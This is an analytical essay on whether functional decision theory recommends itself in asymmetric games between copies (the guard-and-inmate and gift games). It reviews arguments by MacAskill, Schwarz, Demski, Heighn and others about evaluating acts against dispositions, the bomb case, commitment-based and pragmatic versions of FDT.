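A guard who can give up 1 so that the inmate gains 10 knows that she will get −1 if she gives and 0 if she doesn't. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest payoff. If the guard counts only her own payoff, any theory that satisfies this principle recommends keeping the money. Before the copying, however, expected utility favours a rule of giving, worth 4.5, over a rule of keeping, worth 0. So in this game no theory that maximises expected utility beforehand can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and also recommend itself.

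Much of the argument over FDT since 2018 has been about which of these two demands to give up, though most of it has concerned predictors rather than copies.

### Acts and dispositions

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz argued that people can benefit from being irrational. People who would refuse blackmail do better than people who would pay. But Schwarz thinks that once someone has received a threat, it would be insane not to pay $1 to avoid ruin.

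Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring success. If we compare agents who face the same choice, CDT agents do better, because they pay the dollar. If we also count how often each kind of agent faces that choice, FDT agents often do better. An engineer designing an agent should care about the second comparison, but he thinks it doesn't settle what the agent should do once the threat arrives. He admits he can't prove his own measure is the right one.

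MacAskill makes a similar distinction with an example from chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. In the same way, a standard for judging acts can differ from the procedure an agent should run. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as standards for acts and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue for FDT as a procedure, so he finds it odd to compare the three as rivals. He prefers "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if one should be the sort of person who cooperates.

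On this view, the guard is right to defect, and the original agent would have been right to install a rule of cooperating before she was copied. FDT's failure to recommend itself shows only that the two evaluations differ. But a supporter of FDT can't easily use this defence, because it would equally excuse a CDT agent who pays almost $979,000 to stop herself from taking both boxes, and so remove one of the main arguments for preferring FDT.

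Schwarz also suggests that an engineer could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent who cares enough about her copy will cooperate in the guard and inmate game. If she expects the other copy to defect, she must value a gain to that copy at more than ⅔ of the same gain to herself. If she expects it to cooperate, more than ¼ is enough. She makes the gift if she values the inmate's gains at more than a tenth of her own. A selfish agent who foresaw these games would want to acquire such concern, which would change her preferences but not her decision theory.

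### The bomb

To test Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take Right. If the predictor had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put nothing in it. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

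FDT recommends taking Left. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left gives the agent a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs her $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. MacAskill replies that she can see the bomb.

A commenter on his essay pointed out that the case is ambiguous. If the predictor's simulation showed the agent an empty Left box, the simulated agent and the real one saw different things, so an FDT agent who sees a bomb can take Right. The problem for FDT arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

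Abram Demski defended the policy of taking Left in a reply to MacAskill. He argued that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. In the guard and inmate game, the process is the random assignment of roles. Demski's standard implies that the guard should cooperate, and that she should give in the simpler game. But he also said that the standard is clear for games with a single player and doesn't settle games with several. The guard and the inmate are one player if each counts the payoffs of both roles, and two if each counts only her own.

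MacAskill objected that judging acts by earlier beliefs leads to silly results. Suppose someone thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs favoured avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that, even by her earlier beliefs, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like. If she was 60% confident of preferring avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0, always taking avocado is worth 0.6 and taking the one she likes is worth 1. The answer works because learning which sandwich she likes, unlike learning that she is the guard, doesn't put her later interests in conflict with her earlier ones.

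### Whether the two questions are one

Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong, argues that it is wise to do something exactly when it is wise to be the kind of agent who does it, so the act and the kind of agent don't need separate evaluations. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, by the critic omnizoid, responds with the example of a predictor who creates only people she expects to cut off their own legs. Everyone would rather exist without legs than not exist, but anyone who already exists would rather keep their legs.

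Suppose life is worth 10 with legs and 6 without, not existing is worth 0, and the predictor is 99.9% reliable. A disposition to cut is then worth 0.999 × 6 = 5.994, and a disposition to refuse 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. For someone who already exists, though, refusing is worth 10 and cutting 6. Heighn replies that the person's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where refusing would prevent her creation. Omnizoid responds that nobody makes decisions before existing, and that once she exists, no choice can change whether she was created.

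A person who doesn't exist yet can't choose a decision theory, so this case is a poor test of self-endorsement. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a better one. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who would painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. A CDT agent who knew this before falling asleep would commit herself to cutting off her leg, but after waking she would want to be released from that commitment. The agent in the copying games also exists beforehand and can foresee what will happen.

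Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the disposition is worth having, but argues that decision theories are about which acts are wise, not which dispositions are best or how best to program an AI. By that standard, a failure in an asymmetric game wouldn't count against FDT, though he rejects FDT for other reasons. By Heighn's standard, the failure would refute any version of FDT in which the guard defects. The original agent would want to be someone who cooperates in both roles, so cooperating would be wise and FDT's advice would be wrong.

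Omnizoid argues more generally that being rational doesn't always benefit an agent. A demon might torture only very rational people, and nobody would conclude that rationality is irrational. This shows that an agent can suffer for being rational. But Heighn denies that a rational act can differ from the act of the best disposition when everyone's payoff depends only on acts, and the demon example doesn't refute that.

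Another defence of FDT is that an agent facing a predictor can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation, so her choice could help to fill the box. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can suppose the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real agent's money. Even if this defence works in cases with predictors, it doesn't help in cases with copies, because the guard knows that she is the guard and both copies are real.

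Bentham's Bulldog also notes that academic decision theorists almost unanimously reject FDT. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Soares and Levinstein's case for the theory in 2020, but Bentham's Bulldog says that Levinstein doesn't accept FDT. Someone can reject FDT as an account of rational acts and still agree with its supporters about which dispositions are beneficial. The number of supporters is therefore weak evidence of how many philosophers think a theory should recommend itself.

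### What a parent would want

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning their daughter follows FDT would be great news for a parent, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They find it strange that, if another theory were correct, parents would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. They say their main reason for believing in FDT is that its followers achieve more utility.

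Suppose a parent learns that somebody will copy his daughter tomorrow and have the copies play the guard and inmate game. If *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* is right about what FDT recommends, she can expect −0.5 as an FDT agent and 3.5 as someone who cooperates in both roles, so the parent should keep the FDT paper from her. The argument therefore does count against FDT if the asymmetric case succeeds.

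FDT's failure to recommend itself doesn't favour a return to CDT, because CDT agents also get −0.5. If the daughter instead chooses whole policies before learning her role, she gets 3.5 in this game and does as well as an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore treat the failure as a fault in their published formula and keep the argument.

MacAskill objects that what a parent should want depends on what the parent knows. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, but if he knew that she didn't have it, he would hope that she follows CDT. Similarly, a parent who has already seen a million dollars in the opaque box would want his daughter to take both boxes.

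The same thing happens with roles. If the parent cares only about one copy and learns that she is the guard, he should hope that she defects. If he doesn't know her role, he should want both copies to cooperate. The appeal to parents therefore doesn't settle whether to evaluate a choice before or after the role is known, because its answer depends on what the parent knows.

MacAskill also points out that people do best by following rules of thumb rather than any of these theories, because working out every expected utility would take years. A theory can fail to recommend itself for this reason even if all its advice is correct. The fault in the guard and inmate game is different, because an agent who can calculate instantly would still want to follow another rule.

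### Losses that cancel

Any theory loses if someone sets out to punish its followers. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, gives a reason to ignore such losses. It starts with a class of problems in which predictors can simulate what an agent would do but can't see which theory she follows. In this class, all agents, including simulated ones, also have accurate beliefs about the situations they might be in. Outside this class, every problem that punishes FDT has a mirror image that rewards it.

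In Newcomb's Revenge, for example, a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take the extra $1,000 in the ordinary Newcomb problem. An FDT agent who knows that both problems are possible can take this into account when she chooses. But if the predictor deceives the simulated agent into thinking that she faces the ordinary problem, the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 and the real agent does not get the $1,000,000. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor instead rewards agents who would leave the $1,000 in the ordinary problem.

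| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology, with a deceived simulation | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If each problem gets the same weight as its mirror image, the last four rows cancel, and FDT leads by w × $999,000, where w is the weight of Newcomb's problem. But equal weights are an assumption about the world. If Revenge is more likely than Apology by more than 0.999w, CDT leads. The symmetry argument is a good reason to dismiss newly invented demons, but a weaker one if there is evidence that followers of one theory are punished more often than followers of another.

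The weights can also affect what FDT recommends. In the discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one participant imagines a small Newcomb problem, with $1 and $1,000 replacing the usual $1,000 and $1 million, alongside a version of Revenge that pays $1 billion to people who would take the $1. An agent who gives the two problems equal weight should take the $1. FDT's recommendation in the small problem therefore depends on which other problems are possible.

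None of this excuses FDT's loss in the guard and inmate game, because the copies know the rules and nobody checks which theory they follow. Nor could FDT make up the loss in another game where payoffs depend only on what the copies do. The rule that beats FDT is to choose, before learning one's role, the policy with the highest average payoff, and in such games FDT can't average more than that.

Heighn's objection to another case where FDT loses also doesn't apply to the guard and inmate game. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. Heighn calls the problem unfair because the father follows FDT whichever theory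 the son follows. In the guard and inmate game, every player meets a copy of herself, so a CDT agent plays against a CDT agent.

A commenter on Schwarz's essay proposes treating thought experiments like unit tests for code. Each theory is a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and each problem is a program that scores the strategy. The commenter claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replies that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. In problems with copies, that decision determines the result. Cooperation does better if the test averages over both roles, while defection does better if the test scores only the guard and holds the inmate's strategy fixed.

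### Who the agent is

Kollin doubted that any neutral measure could decide between two versions of FDT. A related objection is that we can't rank theories by how much their followers earn if the theories define an agent differently. Imagine a genetic decision theory, under which people with the same genes are the same agent. It recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Twins who follow it earn more than twins who follow CDT, but only because the theory treats a two-player game as one agent's choice. FDT arguably does the same by treating everyone with the same decision function as one agent.

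One reply is that some accounts of what an agent is lead to false predictions. If twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one follows genetic decision theory while the other follows CDT, the first cooperates because she expects her twin to cooperate too, which would give her 2. Her twin defects, so she gets 0. An FDT agent doesn't make this mistake, provided she knows which players compute the same function as she does. This shows that decision functions predict another player's choice better than genes do, but not that money paid to someone with the same function counts as a payment to her.

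In the guard and inmate game, two cooperating copies get 7 between them and two defecting copies get −1. If the agent is the function that both compute, she has gained 8 by cooperating, but if she is the person in the guard's room, she has given up a larger payoff for herself, and the inmate's gain isn't hers. On this objection, the theory's failure to recommend itself would show that its account of the agent changes between the original choice and the guard's, not that a rival theory is better.

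Testing whether a theory endorses itself avoids part of the problem, because the test uses the theory's own valuations instead of a neutral scale. But the theory must still specify whose payoffs the original agent should count once there are two of her.

Some defenders of FDT blame the agent's preferences instead. Suppose somebody copies an agent and lets one copy choose between one scoop of ice cream for herself and two for the other copy. As with the gift, the agent favours the two scoops before the copying, but the copy who chooses favours the one. CDT agents have this problem too, so the fault may not lie with any decision theory. Perhaps nobody can consistently care only about whichever copy she turns out to be.

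Someone who thinks such selfishness is irrational can give that answer. It is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their twins cooperate out of self-interest. If followers of FDT must care about their copies, Schwarz's CDT agents can care about theirs and cooperate too.

### Keeping the advice as a commitment

Two proposals from July 2026 try to save what is useful in FDT. One presents it as advice to commit, as early as possible, to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes this commitment behaves like an FDT agent, but she doesn't have to believe that her choice affects a past prediction, or that refusing blackmail is rational once the threat arrives. Like Parfit's man with the drug, she has arranged to act irrationally because doing so benefits her.

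With the bomb in front of her, she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. The proposal acknowledges that whether a human could do this is an empirical question.

If the agent makes the commitment before it is copied, both copies inherit it. They cooperate as guard and inmate, and the guard makes the gift. The commitment can also require a different action in each role. If the guard gets 20 for defecting alone, the best commitment is to defect as guard and cooperate as inmate.

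The advice is less clear for an agent who first hears of the commitment when she is already the guard. Before the copying, it would have been good for her to commit to giving, but if she adopts the commitment now, she loses 1 and gains nothing. If she follows CDT, she has a reason to exclude games that have already begun from the commitment. According to the proposal, such exclusions are unimportant because hardly anyone has been the subject of a sufficiently detailed prediction before committing herself. But a copy has every disposition of the original, so two people copied last week would have good reason to care exactly when the commitment takes effect.

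On this approach, a theory of rational acts is not at fault if its followers want to bind themselves, because commitments exist to provide what the theory lacks. A failure would matter more if the general commitment itself turned out to be a bad one to make in some asymmetric game, because the only justification for that commitment is that making it is beneficial.

### A version that starts from CDT

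The other proposal, a pragmatic version of FDT, avoids reasoning about impossible outputs. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that compute the same thing as her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs. If f is her process and g is the other, she needs relabellings φ and ψ such that

g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. If acting on such a match has a higher expected utility than following CDT, after allowing for the chance that the match isn't real, she acts on it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

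This partly answers MacAskill, who describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. He argues that there is no fact about whether the two run the same algorithm, because it depends on what the sign means. The pragmatic agent doesn't need such a fact, because she can use one calculator to predict the other by adding or removing the minus sign.

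For the guard and the inmate, φ can swap the two roles and ψ can leave the acts as they are. Let q be the guard's confidence that this match is real, and suppose the inmate defects if it isn't. Cooperating is worth 4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4 to the guard and defecting is worth 0, so she cooperates if q is above 50%. The inmate's threshold is the same. In the harsher version of the game, where each copy loses 3 more by cooperating alone, the threshold rises to 7/11, or about 64%.

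But the proposal has the agent choose a whole map from inputs to outputs, which allows another match. Since both copies run the same code, the guard could suppose that the inmate will follow whatever map the guard chooses. If each copy picks the map that is best for her own role, both defect, just as they do when they compare whole policies after learning their roles. To avoid this, the agent must either count the payoffs of both roles or reject that match because the inmate will not choose the map that is best for the guard.

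| Average payoff to each copy | Guard and inmate game | Harsher version | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitment, made before the copying | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| General commitment, first considered by a CDT agent who knows her role | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pragmatic FDT, swapping roles | 3.5 if q is above 50% | 3.5 if q is above 64% | 0 |
| Pragmatic FDT, each copy choosing a map for her own benefit | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

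The pragmatic guard keeps the money in the gift game because the inmate makes no choice that could match hers. Before the copying, she would have wanted to bind herself to give, so this version of FDT doesn't recommend itself either. A defender could reply that it is designed to follow CDT when no useful match exists.

The same proposal compares the bomb to ransomware. An extortionist who expects a company to refuse doesn't usually attack it, and a company that refuses and gets attacked by mistake is harmed by a policy that normally protects it. Critics judge refusal by what happens to the company under attack, while defenders judge it as a policy. According to the proposal, the word "rational" probably can't settle which of them is right. The gift game makes it harder to avoid choosing between these views, because one of the two copies is the guard every time they play, whereas a refuser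 meets the bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases.
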